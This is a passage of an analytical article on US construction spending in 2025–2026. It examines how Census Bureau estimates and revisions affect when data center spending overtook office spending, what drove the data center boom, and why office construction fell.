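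The Bureau calculates the factors with a program called X-13ARIMA-SEATS, which allows for holidays that move from year to year where relevant. The Bureau reruns the program every month, so a strong January can change the estimate of what is normal for December, and therefore December's annual rate.

Data center spending is harder to adjust well for seasonality than spending on most buildings. When spending is climbing quickly, an ordinary winter slowdown may appear only as a smaller increase than usual, and the program has to separate the seasonal effect from the underlying growth using data that start in 2014.

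### The cycle of revisions

The Bureau normally publishes its first estimate on the first working day of the second month after the work was done. It revises the figure in each of the next two releases, and again in the annual revision the following July. The dates for October 2026, from the Census Bureau's *Press Release Dates for 2026 & 2027*, show the usual sequence:

- 1 December 2026: the first estimate, which included the $105.2 billion rate for data centers
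- 4 January 2027: first revision, published with the November data
- 1 February 2027: second revision, published with the December data
- 1 July 2027: annual revision, published with the May data

The monthly revisions come mainly from late replies. When an owner replies, the Bureau replaces the imputed figure with the reported one. It also recalculates the imputed figures for other projects, because the new reply changes the share of work used to estimate them. If late reports lowered the December share from 4.6 to 4.2 percent, the estimate for the $1 billion data center would drop from $46 million to $42 million, even though its owner still had not replied.

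The first revision changes the estimate for total private construction by an average of 0.75 percent, up or down, according to the September 2026 release. The release has no equivalent figure for data centers. Revisions to a single type of building are probably larger, because errors cancel out less across fewer projects.

The annual revision goes back further. In July 2022, according to its notices, the U.S. Census Bureau revised the unadjusted figures back to January 2020 and the seasonally adjusted figures back to January 2015. It includes the extra five years because a longer run of data gives more reliable estimates of seasonal patterns. If the July 2027 revision follows the same schedule, it will change the December 2025 figures again.

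A single large project can noticeably change the total. An owner replying for the first time is supposed to report the work done in every month since construction began. If the owner of the $1 billion data center first replied at the end of 2025 and reported $70 million for each month of that year, where the Bureau had imputed an average of about $41 million, the correction would add about $350 million to the 2025 total before weighting.

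The Bureau sometimes revises the figures because the list has changed. In 2019, it adjusted its estimates from January of that year onward to account for additional projects it had identified as eligible for the list.

Revisions to the private office category, which includes data centers, were unusually large in 2026. In February the Bureau put the annual rate for September 2025 at $90.0 billion. By November it had raised that estimate by 16 percent, to $104.4 billion.

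## When data centers overtook offices, by definition and by revision

On the first official estimates, data centers overtook ordinary offices in December 2025. On the latest estimates they did so in April 2025, and broader definitions of an office give dates as late as June 2026:

| Data centers compared with | Before the July 2026 revision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| General offices | December 2025 | April 2025 |
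| All other private offices (general offices, banks and a small remainder) | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| All other offices, private and government | not reached by April 2026 | about June 2026 |

### The first estimates for December

Data centers' lead of $0.08 billion in December 2025 was over general offices alone. Taking the $3.57 billion for data centers away from the $7.27 billion private office category leaves $3.70 billion for all the other private offices, so on that definition data centers were still slightly behind. The U.S. Census Bureau also counted $1.26 billion of work on government offices, which puts them much further behind:

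| Offices included | Work done in December 2025 | Data centers' lead |
|---|---|---|
| General offices | $3.49 billion | $0.08 billion |
| All other private offices | $3.70 billion | –$0.13 billion |
| All other offices, private and government | $4.97 billion | –$1.40 billion |

General offices are closest to what most people picture as an office building, and Bloomberg used them for its story. But people also work at desks in banks and county administration buildings, so each of the broader definitions is reasonable too. The government figure is the hardest to use, because the monthly release has only one line for government offices, which presumably includes any data centers that governments build for themselves.

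The choice of definition explains why one analyst gave a later date. Richter (2026), in *Construction of Data Centers, Power Plants, Factories, and Office Buildings*, wrote that data centers had passed offices for the first time in January 2026, at an annual rate of $47 billion, against $46 billion for offices. Richter doesn't say which offices the $46 billion covers, but it matches all private offices other than data centers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Value of Construction Put in Place* (2026), a set of tables released the same day, puts the private office category at $93.2 billion in January, including $46.9 billion for data centers, which leaves $46.3 billion for other offices.

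In December, the category was at $92.2 billion and data centers were at $45.9 billion, so the same subtraction also leaves $46.3 billion. Data centers were $0.4 billion behind in December and $0.6 billion ahead in January.

Construction Owners' *Data Centers Overtake Office Construction* (2026) also gave January as the first month that data center spending exceeded office spending, but its $43.7 billion figure for offices covers only general offices. By that definition, data centers were already ahead in December, so the January date looks like a mistake.

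### Sampling error in the December lead

The Census Bureau's monthly releases include a sampling error for the private office category as a whole but not for data centers or general offices. The nearest substitute is the set of annual errors for 2024 in the bureau's *Annual Value of Private Nonresidential Construction Put in Place By Region*. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard error as a percentage of the estimate, was 1.8 percent for data centers and 2.1 percent for general offices.

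Applying those percentages to December 2025 gives a rough test:

1. The standard error for data centers is 1.8 percent of $3.57 billion, or $0.064 billion.
2. The standard error for general offices is 2.1 percent of $3.49 billion, or $0.073 billion.
3. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.064² + 0.073²), or $0.097 billion.
4. Multiplying by 1.645 gives the 90 percent margin that the Bureau uses in its releases, which is $0.16 billion.

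The margin of error is twice the gap, so the true difference could have been anything from a $0.24 billion lead for data centers to a $0.08 billion lead for offices. That range includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant by the Bureau's standard. If sampling were the only source of error, the odds that data centers were ahead would be about four to one.

One weakness of the calculation is that it uses full-year errors, while a figure for a single month is less precise because errors partly average out over twelve months. For private offices, the coefficient of variation was 1.3 percent for 2024 and 1.5 percent for December 2025. Raising the other two coefficients in the same proportion widens the margin of error to about $0.19 billion.

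The assumption that the two errors are independent is less of a problem. If they were positively correlated, the margin of error would be narrower, but the correlation would have to be about 0.76 for a gap of $0.08 billion to be significant. That seems far too high for two estimates based on different buildings.

The biggest weakness is that the margin leaves out errors from imputation and from the 25 percent addition, either of which could easily be larger than the gap.

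Monthly volatility is another reason for caution. Even after seasonal adjustment, data center spending rises or falls by an average of 5.6 percent from one month to the next, compared with 2.6 percent for general offices, according to the Census Bureau's diagnostics for the adjustment. Data centers led by 2.3 percent in December, so a typical monthly change in either series could have created or erased the lead.

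The lead grew in January. A Reddit post, republished as *Construction Spending on Data Centers Continues to Outpace Office Construction* (2026), compared December and January using the files released in March. By then the Bureau had revised December's annual rates to $45.9 billion for data centers and $43.9 billion for general offices. That $2.0 billion gap was about equal to its 90 percent margin of error. January's gap was $3.2 billion, well outside the margin even after widening it for a single month. On the data available in spring 2026, January was therefore the first month in which data centers led general offices by more than sampling error could easily explain.

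In one part of the country, data centers may have taken the lead a year or more earlier. The Bureau's regional figures for 2024 are:

| Region | Data centers | General offices |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | $0.5 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Midwest | $8.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| South | $15.5 billion | $23.3 billion |
| West | $7.1 billion | $9.0 billion |
| United States | $31.1 billion | $53.0 billion |

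The Midwest's $0.3 billion lead is also within its sampling margin of about $0.7 billion. In the Northeast, builders did about 26 times as much work on general offices as on data centers. All these figures predate the July 2026 revision.

### The revision of July 2026

The Census Bureau published its annual revision of construction spending data on 1 July 2026. The revision changed unadjusted figures from January 2024 onward and seasonally adjusted figures from January 2019 onward, according to *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026), an article from ACEC, an association of engineering firms.

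The revision raised the private office category a great deal. The change is clear from comparing the Bureau's February release with the one the Census Bureau published in November:

| Private office category | February 2026 release | November 2026 release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, annual rate | $90.0 billion | $104.4 billion | up 16% |
| September 2025, unadjusted | $7.90 billion | $9.12 billion | up 15% |
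| January to September 2025, unadjusted | $67.2 billion | $77.5 billion | up 15% |

Builders had therefore done about $10 billion more work in those nine months than the Bureau had estimated.

Most of the upward revision seems to have been in data centers. In February, The Real Deal's *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction* (2026) put data center spending for October 2025 at an annual rate of about $42 billion. In December, Peck reported that the October 2026 rate of $105.2 billion was 93.9 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about $54 billion for October 2025. The estimate for October 2025 had therefore risen by about $12 billion, or nearly 30 percent. The estimate for the whole private office category had risen by $14.4 billion for September, which leaves only a little for offices and banks.

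That increase moved the crossover eight months earlier. Peck's chart of the revised annual rates shows data centers passing general offices in April 2025. In the old data, data centers were still well behind that month. Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026) reported a rate of $50.7 billion for April 2026, up 28.1 percent from a year earlier, which implies $39.6 billion for April 2025. The private office category was at about $89 billion in both January and August 2025, which would leave about $49 billion for offices and banks.

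Data centers may not have kept the lead they took in April 2025. KPMG's *Construction spending lags overall* (2026) reported that data center spending in May 2026 was 23 percent higher than a year earlier. A month later, KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026) put June spending 7 percent above May's and 45.8 percent above that of June 2025. The yearly increase could rise that much in one month only if spending fell about 10 percent between May and June 2025, or if the Bureau has since substantially raised its estimate for May 2026.

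Figures for the following month also suggest a weak summer. Axios (2026) reported a rate of just over $75 billion for July 2026, up nearly 60 percent from a year earlier. That implies roughly $47 billion for July 2025, well below the $54 billion for October. Data centers could have edged ahead of offices in spring 2025, fallen behind in the summer, and passed them again in the autumn.

Poleg's *Office Obsolescence Ratio* makes a stricter comparison, between data centers and all other private offices, using annual rates from the revised Census files. By this measure, spending on data centers passed spending on those offices in November 2025, two months earlier than Richter had found with the unrevised data. By June 2026 it was 44 percent higher.

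#### Possible reasons for the revision

The U.S. Census Bureau didn't explain in its November release why the estimates changed so much. In past notices, it described most July revisions simply as "normal". In 2005, 2010 and 2014, it also aligned the construction figures with a separate survey of companies' capital expenditure. Those revisions changed the unadjusted figures for six or seven years, while the 2026 revision went back only to January 2024. The shorter period suggests a routine revision rather than a change of method.

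In a routine revision, late replies from the owners of very large projects are the likeliest cause.

Data centers can't explain all of the revisions, though. The Bureau also raised its September 2025 estimate for private amusement and recreation buildings by 15 percent, almost as much as for the private office category, and lowered its estimate for factories by 5 percent.

The original reports accurately described the figures available at the time, but in the current data December 2025 is no longer the first month in which data center spending exceeded office spending. The new dates could also change, because the July 2027 revision will probably cover all of them.

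### Adding government offices

Before the revision, data centers were far behind private and government offices combined. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Private Construction Spending* (2026) put the private office category at $97.4 billion for April 2026, the last month published under the old estimates. That included $50.7 billion for data centers, leaving $46.7 billion for private offices. Government offices would have added about $16 billion, bringing the office total to roughly $63 billion.

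The revised figures give a crossover in about June 2026. The calculation starts with two growth rates from the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, reported in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (Obando, 2026). Data center spending rose 8.6 percent in September and had grown at an annualized rate of 217 percent since May. Over four months, that is a 47 percent increase, since 1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47 is about 3.17.

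The private office category rose from $115.2 billion in May to $145.6 billion in September, an increase of $30.5 billion. Suppose that spending on all other private offices was flat and data centers accounted for the whole increase. A rise of $30.5 billion is 47 percent only if data centers started at about $65 billion and ended at about $95 billion. Filling in the months between gives:

| Month in 2026 | All office construction, including data centers and government | Data centers (calculated) | All other offices (calculated) |
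|---|---|---|---|
| May | $131.6 billion | $65 billion | $67 billion |
| June | $138.6 billion | $72 billion | $67 billion |
| July | $146.9 billion | $80 billion | $67 billion |
| August | $154.6 billion | $88 billion | $67 billion |
| September | $162.3 billion | $95 billion | $67 billion |

The calculated figures fit the other evidence well. They show an 8.6 percent increase for September, the same as the reported increase, and they put data centers 43 percent ahead of all other private offices in June, compared with Poleg's 44 percent.

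June is a safer date than May for when data centers overtook all other offices. Data centers were ahead by about $5 billion in June, but May is too close to tell. If spending on other private offices fell by even half a billion dollars over the summer, the two would have been about level in May.

### From December 2025 to October 2026

Data center spending rose for 11 straight months, from December 2025 to October 2026, according to Peck. The run began in the month that Bloomberg had identified as the crossover.

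Growth was much faster in the second half of the run. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reported that the October rate was $49.7 billion higher than at the start of the year, which implies a starting rate of about $55.5 billion in the revised data. Spending grew by roughly $10 billion by May and by another $40 billion over the next five months, rising at least 8 percent in each of them.

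The increase over the same month of the previous year also kept getting larger:

| Month in 2026 | Increase over a year earlier, as first reported |
|---|---|
| May | 23% |
| June | 45.8% |
| July | nearly 60% |
| August | 73.2% |
| October | 93.9% |

The August figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026). Part of the acceleration reflects weak spending in the summer of 2025, which gave June and July a lower base for comparison. October didn't have this low base, because spending had recovered to about $54 billion by October 2025.

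Higher prices explain only a small part of the growth. KPMG reported that input costs for nonresidential construction rose 8.4 percent over the year to June 2026. If data center costs rose at about that rate over the year to October, the amount of work still grew by nearly 80 percent.

The Bureau has tended to revise recent estimates upward. KPMG first reported a 7 percent rise for June, but by December the estimate for that month was at least 8 percent. The first estimate for July was just over $75 billion, and the November release implies about $80 billion. The October figure could well go up too, although two months are too few to count on it.

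General office spending changed little by comparison, falling 1 percent in October to an annual rate of $45.9 billion. The $43.7 billion first published for January predates the revision, so the higher October figure doesn't show a recovery. In Peck's chart, office spending peaked at $72.9 billion in February 2020 and had fallen 37 percent by October 2026. Data center spending passed that peak in July 2026.

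October was also the first month in which data center spending topped $100 billion at an annual rate. It reached $105.2 billion, 2.3 times general office spending. Data centers made up more than two-thirds of the private office category, up from 11 percent before the pandemic. The $59.3 billion gap between data center and general office spending was about 17 times the 90 percent sampling margin, using the same method as for December 2025.

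October's figures are the latest until the Bureau publishes November's on 4 January 2027. Anirban Basu, the chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, expects projects already approved to keep the boom going for "the next few quarters".

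## Why spending on data center buildings rose

Spending on data center buildings rose because technology companies wanted more computing capacity than existing buildings could hold, at first mainly for cloud services and later for AI as well. Private data center construction spending rose from $8.5 billion in 2019 to $31.1 billion in 2024 and, on the revised figures, about $50 billion in 2025. Higher prices account for part of the increase, but the amount of construction work also roughly tripled between 2021 and early 2026.

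The best evidence that demand drove the boom is that buildings filled up as fast as builders finished them. CBRE, a commercial property company, reports in *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* (2026) that capacity in the eight largest markets grew 36 percent in 2025, yet the vacancy rate fell to a record low of 1.4 percent and rents rose 6.5 percent. If developers had been building ahead of demand, vacancies would have risen and rents would probably have fallen.

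### The annual and regional figures

The U.S. Census Bureau's annual tables, as they stood before the July 2026 revision, show when and where the growth happened:

| Year | United States | South | Midwest | West | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $8.5 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2020 | $9.2 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
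| 2021 | $9.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2022 | $12.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2023 | $20.0 billion | $8.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $6.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $31.1 billion | $15.5 billion | $8.0 billion | $7.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

Spending was already rising before the rush to build for AI chatbots. It rose 27 percent in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. Much of the 59 percent rise in 2023 must have come from projects that companies had planned or started earlier. The chatbot boom explains the growth in 2024 and later much better than the growth in 2022 and 2023.

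The South, which includes Virginia and Texas, accounted for half of the 2024 total. Spending there hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, when most of the national increase was in the West, but it more than tripled over the next two years.

The figure of about $50 billion for 2025 comes from Construction Analytics' *Construction Briefs Dec 2026* (2026), a forecaster's running commentary on the official data. It forecasts $80 billion for 2026. It also reports that the July revision added about $8 billion to the 2025 total, which implies an earlier estimate of about $42 billion.

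The revision also covered 2024 and probably raised that year's $31.1 billion, although Construction Analytics gives no separate data center figure for the 2024 revision. Comparing $50 billion with $31.1 billion therefore mixes a revised estimate with an unrevised one and probably exaggerates the growth in 2025. The unrevised figures show an increase of about 35 percent.

Construction starts, which count a project's full value in the month work begins, give more recent data on where data centers are being built. ConstructConnect, which sells data on building projects, put Virginia's 2025 data center starts at $15.3 billion, according to Construction Owners' *Data center boom powers 2026 construction*. Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas came next, so the top four states were all in the South.

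The Midwest's share of construction starts has since grown. In *September 2026 Data Center Report*, ConstructConnect's monthly review, Guckes and Bell (2026) counted more than $10 billion of starts in each of four states over the first seven months of 2026. Three of them (Indiana, Illinois and Michigan) are in the Midwest, and the fourth is North Carolina. The Midwest's share of spending should therefore rise as that work proceeds. Of the projects due to start in the rest of 2026, the South had 71 percent by value, the Midwest 20 percent, the West 9 percent and the Northeast almost none.

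Data center developers are moving to remote areas mainly for electricity and land. Faster long-distance networks have helped by letting companies train AI models in places they once considered too far away.

### From a company's plan to a monthly figure

Epoch AI and Axios estimate that buildings and their sites account for only about $20 billion to $32 billion of every $100 billion of capital expenditure on AI data centers. Some of those buildings may be abroad. If a technology company leases a data center, the building cost usually appears in the developer's accounts rather than the technology company's.

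The company or its developer then needs a site, permits and a contract for electricity. Most tenants signing leases in mid-2026 took space due in 2028, according to *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), a summary of research by the property company JLL.

Most estimates put construction spending a year or more behind planning. The Dodge Momentum Index, which tracks nonresidential projects as they enter planning, leads construction spending by a full year, according to Construction Dive (2025). The analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Building Design+Construction, attributes the steep rise in data center construction that began in late 2024 to capital expenditure commitments companies made in 2023 and early 2024.

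Once work begins, builders take one to three years to finish a large project. Starts therefore jump well before spending does:

| Period | Data center starts |
|---|---|
| 2024 | about $27 billion |
| January to July 2025 | $27.5 billion |
| August to December 2025 | $50.2 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $81.5 billion |
| July 2026 | $2.7 billion |

The 2025 figures come from the *February 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) and add up to $77.7 billion. The *August 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026), the source for the first half of 2026, gives a revised 2025 total of $72.5 billion.

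More than half of the 2025 starts, $44.4 billion, came in the last three months of the year, too late to add much to that year's spending. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Percent Distribution of Value Put in Place Each Month* gives the typical pace for projects of $100 million or more, which is fastest about a year after the start. Applying it to the two largest groups of starts gives:

| Starts | Value | Work in December 2025 | Work in October 2026 |
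|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $44.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $81.5 billion | none | $3.4 billion |
| Both | $125.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $5.4 billion |

The increase of $4.1 billion a month is about $50 billion at an annual rate, and the official rate also rose by about $50 billion between the start of 2026 and October. The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out older projects that were winding down and newer ones that started after June, and ConstructConnect may count some costs that the Census Bureau excludes. Still, the calculation shows that the surge in spending in the second half of 2026 was about what the earlier surge in starts should have produced.

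The Census Bureau estimates most private nonresidential work from the pace of other projects, so its figures would rise in roughly this way after a jump in construction starts even if some of the data centers had stalled.

### How much of the increase is higher prices

Our World in Data publishes the Census series in 2021 prices, using the Bureau of Economic Analysis's mix of price indexes for industrial buildings and warehouses.

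On that basis, builders did just over $2.4 billion of data center work in January 2026, nearly three times as much as in late 2022, according to Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026). That was about 2.9 times the 2021 monthly average of $0.83 billion. In current dollars, January's annual rate, as first published, was 4.7 times the total for 2021. Dividing 4.7 by 2.9 implies that prices had risen by about 60 percent. The true rise was probably a little smaller, because the inflation-adjusted figure for January isn't corrected for the winter slowdown.

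Inflation-adjusted spending has continued to grow. A later version of the series, quoted in Arkolith's *Data Centers Become the June Construction Bright Spot* (2026), rose 22 percent, from $3.02 billion in June 2025 to $3.69 billion in May 2026. This increase came before the steepest part of the boom.

The two indexes may understate how fast data center costs have risen. Electrical systems make up about half the cost of a data center, a far larger share than in a warehouse. Data centers are also concentrated in places where builders are short of workers. Oxford Economics (2026) found that construction costs in the major data center markets were rising about twice as fast as the national average. Workers with the right technical skills can reportedly double their pay by moving to data center projects (Oxford Economics, *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures*).

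The choice of price measure also matters. KPMG's *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026) reported that input prices, excluding labor, rose 7.2 percent over the year to July. Construction Analytics argues that input prices are a poor guide to what owners pay, because they leave out labor, productivity and contractors' margins, and because contracts often stop builders from passing on higher costs immediately. It estimates a 5.2 percent rise in the price of finished nonresidential buildings in 2026.

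The choice of cost measure makes little difference to estimates of recent growth. Even if data center costs rose by twice Construction Analytics' figure of 5.2 percent, the amount of work still grew by 76 percent over the year to October 2026.

#### Cost per square foot and per megawatt

The cost per square foot of data centers has risen much more steeply. Guckes and Bell put the average at $818 for projects started in the first seven months of 2026, 57 percent more than in 2025. If the entire increase were inflation, the amount of construction work would have grown by less than 25 percent over the year to October.

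Most of the increase probably isn't due to inflation, because AI equipment needs more power and cooling per square foot. Racks of ordinary servers once drew 3 to 10 kilowatts each and could be cooled with air, according to CBRE (2026). Racks of AI servers that draw 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling.

One megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) of equipment fills 100 racks at 10 kilowatts per rack, but only ten at 100 kilowatts. The denser racks take up far less floor space, but the building needs about as much wiring and backup power as before, plus pipes for liquid cooling. The cost per square foot can therefore rise sharply while the cost per megawatt changes much less. CBRE says developers have not yet started buying smaller sites, however.

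The averages also depend heavily on the method. In February, ConstructConnect's economists put the 2025 average at $1,033 per square foot. In August, after dropping the most and least expensive tenth of projects, they put it at $514. Such a large difference makes the series a poor measure of inflation.

Megawatts are a better unit because companies buy data centers for the computing power they can support. Epoch AI's current estimate works out to $12 million per megawatt for everything except servers and networking equipment. Bond sales give a rough check on that figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the developer Meridian Arc sold $5.7 billion of bonds to build a 430-megawatt campus in Indiana, or about $13 million per megawatt. The bonds may also cover interest and other costs, and the developer may have added its own money.

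Epoch AI's estimate in late 2025 was higher, at $14 million per megawatt. The decrease may reflect better data more than lower costs, but it is no evidence that the cost per megawatt has risen by close to 57 percent.

### Who pays for the work

Technology companies own some of their data centers and lease others from developers. In mid-2026, JLL counted 66 gigawatts of capacity under construction in North America. Owners were building 28 gigawatts of that, or 42 percent, for their own use. That share was about 20 percent in the 2010s, according to GlobeSt's *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026).

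A large technology company can pay for its own buildings from profits or by selling bonds, so it doesn't need a separate lender for each project. It can also cut its plans quickly if its priorities change.

A developer usually needs to sign a tenant first and then borrow against the lease. For example, Related Digital and Blackstone borrowed $16 billion to build a campus that Oracle is leasing in Saline Township, Michigan. Owners or tenants had already committed to 95 percent of the capacity in JLL's count, which makes borrowing easier.

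But the value of a lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay. Some newer tenants are AI companies, or small cloud companies serving them, that have short histories and weak credit ratings. Steele reports that developers with such tenants pay about 2 to 3 percentage points more in interest. On a loan of $5.7 billion, that would add $114 million to $171 million a year. CBRE reports that data center owners are becoming more selective about tenants for this reason.

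Developers will also have to replace their construction loans with long-term debt once the buildings open. JLL expects more than $700 billion of such borrowing over the 30 months from mid-2026. If lenders lost confidence, new projects would decline first. Spending would fall later, because builders would probably finish most projects that already had a loan and a tenant.

### What limits building

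Electricity is the main constraint on data center construction. CBRE reports that utilities can't build transmission lines nearly as fast as demand for power is growing, partly because a larger line may need a wider strip of land and the consent of every owner along it. Some developers install their own generators to use while they wait for a grid connection.

Electrical and cooling equipment is also scarce. Fitting out space for a tenant used to take weeks and now takes several months. Converting an air-cooled data center to liquid cooling can add delays of more than six months.

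These shortages delay work, which lowers spending in the short run, but they also raise prices and lead companies to reserve sites and equipment years ahead. In May 2026 Construction Analytics forecast that power shortages would slow the growth of data center spending to 20 to 25 percent a year. Spending then rose by well over half in five months. Power is evidently limiting how much companies can build, but at a much higher level than the forecast assumed.

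#### Local opposition and the 2026 elections

Public opposition to data centers has grown along with the industry. JLL reports that 79 percent of Americans support US leadership in AI but only 14 percent support building data centers in their own community. Residents object to the noise, land and water use, and the effect on electricity bills. *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* (Walter-Warner, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have scrapped multibillion-dollar projects, and that some lawmakers have proposed moratoriums on construction.

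Developers canceled 25 projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024, according to Construction Analytics. It also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that $170 billion of planned AI data centers have been blocked, delayed or canceled since 2024. If that amount includes servers, as announced prices often do, the buildings would account for roughly $35 billion to $55 billion. That would be substantial, but much less than the about $180 billion of data center starts that ConstructConnect counted between January 2024 and June 2026. Some of the stalled projects may also move elsewhere.

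State governments have begun charging large electricity users more. Virginia introduced a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year would pay about $96 million, which is small compared with the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building and equipping a site of about that size.

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 came too late to affect the October figures. Any restrictions that newly elected officials place on data centers will reduce permits and starts first, and spending perhaps a year later. Phillips (2026), in *Data center construction spending surged in July*, described the backlash against data centers as bipartisan and suggested that it might be one reason for the summer's surge. If companies are hurrying to build before the rules tighten, some of the growth in 2026 is spending that would otherwise have come in later years.

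### Why capacity under construction fell in 2025

CBRE found that data center capacity under construction fell by nearly 6 percent during 2025, the first decline since 2020. Spending on data center construction set records in the same year. The two figures can move in opposite directions because one measures the capacity being built and the other measures the money spent.

CBRE's figure is the total capacity of unfinished data centers on a given date. It rises when developers start a project and falls when they complete one. In 2025 they completed about 2,500 megawatts in the eight markets, while the unfinished total fell by about 360, so they must have started about 2,140 megawatts, assuming they canceled no projects already under way. Construction spending covers work on all of these projects, including the completed ones.

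CBRE's count also leaves out most data center construction. It covers leased data centers in eight markets, where about 6 gigawatts were under construction at the end of 2025. JLL counted more than 35 gigawatts across North America at about the same time, including data centers that technology companies were building for themselves. About 64 percent of JLL's total was in newer markets such as West Texas, and that share had reached 77 percent by mid-2026.

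The decline was also short. CBRE's figures for the eight markets are:

| Date | Capacity under construction |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6,350 megawatts |
| Middle of 2025 | 5,243 megawatts |
| End of 2025 | 5,994 megawatts |
| Middle of 2026 | 7,481 megawatts |

The mid-2025 figure comes from GlobeSt's *Data center vacancy hits record low despite sharp growth in development* (2025), and the latest one from CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Construction had begun to recover by the end of 2025. The mid-year low fits the signs of a weak summer in the revised Census data, so construction may really have paused.

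CBRE blames the decline on delays in getting permits, zoning approvals and power, not on weak demand. The low vacancy rate supports that explanation.

### Whether the growth will continue

Annual spending will almost certainly rise in 2027. If it stayed at October's annual rate of $105.2 billion, the 2027 total would be about 31 percent above the $80 billion that Construction Analytics forecasts for 2026. If builders worked at the typical pace, they would also still have had about $80 billion of work left at the end of October on projects started between October 2025 and June 2026.

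Guckes and Bell counted 85 more data center projects due to start between August and December 2026, worth a combined $78.7 billion, although they warn that some may never break ground. ConstructConnect's *Autumn 2026 Construction Starts Forecast* raised the company's forecast for all construction starts in 2026, partly because of data centers.

Forecasters have mostly been too cautious. The American Institute of Architects' *July 2026 Consensus Construction Forecast* (2026) predicted that data center spending would grow 33 percent in 2026 and 25 percent in 2027, from $50 billion in 2025 to about $66 billion and then $83 billion. Builders had done $54 billion of work by the end of September, and October's annual rate was well above the forecast for 2027. Between August and November, Construction Analytics raised its forecast of growth in 2026 from $20 billion to $30 billion.

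JLL expects vacancies to stay close to zero through 2028. JLL and CBRE both earn money from data center deals, so their outlook warrants some caution, but their figures on vacancies and leases agree.

At $12 million per megawatt, the buildings for JLL's 66 gigawatts would cost about $790 billion, or seven and a half years of spending at October's rate. The remaining US cost would be lower, because the count covers all of North America and builders have already done some of the work. Even so, either spending has much further to rise or many of the campuses are far from fully under construction. In the second case, owners could still cancel later phases without abandoning a half-finished building.

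One reason to expect data center spending to fall eventually is that factory construction did. It boomed after 2021, peaked in late 2024 and had fallen 32 percent by September 2026 as builders finished many projects that had started around the same time. Construction Analytics expects data centers to follow the same pattern "in coming years", though in August it forecast no decline in their annual rate for the next 36 months.

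Starts are also volatile. They fell from $22.3 billion in June 2026 to $2.7 billion in July, even though each month had 23 projects. A single campus can cost more than $10 billion, so one slow month is weak evidence of a slowdown, though several in a row would be a warning sign.

The largest cloud companies account for 59 percent of tenant demand in JLL's figures, so a change of plan at a few of them could greatly affect demand. Small cloud companies and specialist AI companies account for another 18 percent, and many of them rely on continued funding from investors.

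If companies started no new data centers, spending would fall slowly at first and then quickly. Construction Analytics estimates that, for nonresidential buildings in general, about 20 percent of a year's spending comes from projects started that year, 50 percent from those started the year before and 30 percent from older ones. If data centers follow this pattern and spending would otherwise have been steady, ending all new starts on 1 January 2027 would leave spending 20 percent below its 2026 level in 2027 and 70 percent below that level in 2028.

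## Why office construction fell

Office construction fell because companies needed less space once many of their staff worked partly from home, and because higher building costs and interest rates made new offices unprofitable in most places. The official figures show the drop late. In dollar terms, builders did nearly as much work on general offices in 2023 as in 2019:

| Year | General office construction |
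|---|---|
| 2019 | $66.8 billion |
| 2020 | $68.7 billion |
| 2021 | $65.6 billion |
| 2022 | $67.7 billion |
| 2023 | $65.0 billion |
| 2024 | $53.0 billion |
| 2025, before the July 2026 revision | about $45 billion |
| 2025, after it | about $51 billion |

The figures up to 2024 come from the U.S. Census Bureau's annual tables. The July 2026 revision probably changed the last of them.

The 2025 figures are estimates. Before the revision, the private office category totaled $89.7 billion for the year. Subtracting about $42 billion for data centers and $3 billion for banks and the small remainder leaves about $45 billion for offices. After the revision, the Census Bureau put the category at $77.5 billion for the first nine months. If spending continued at September's pace, the full-year total was about $104 billion. Subtracting $50 billion for data centers and the same $3 billion leaves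 about $51 billion for offices, though that could be off by a few billion.

Two-thirds of the 2024 drop was in the Northeast, where spending fell 24 percent, and the West, where it fell 31 percent. Spending fell only 12 percent in the South, which had the largest increase in data center work. If data centers had been taking builders and money away from offices, the South should have had one of the steepest falls.

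### Why the drop came so long after the pandemic began

Office projects of $100 million or more finished in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 28.8 months to build, and those of $10 million to just under $100 million took 18.0 months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion*. A large tower started in February 2020, just before the pandemic closed most offices, would typically have been under construction until the middle of 2022.

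That explains why spending held up in 2020 and 2021, but not why it was still $65.0 billion in 2023. Developers must have kept starting projects after the pandemic began, and prices also hid part of the fall. Richter reports that the cost of constructing nonresidential buildings rose 36 percent over 2021 and 2022 and then stayed fairly stable until mid-2025. Dividing by 1.36 gives a rough idea of the amount of work at 2020 prices:

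| Year | Spending | At 2020 prices | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $68.7 billion | $68.7 billion | – |
| 2023 | $65.0 billion | $48 billion | down 30% |
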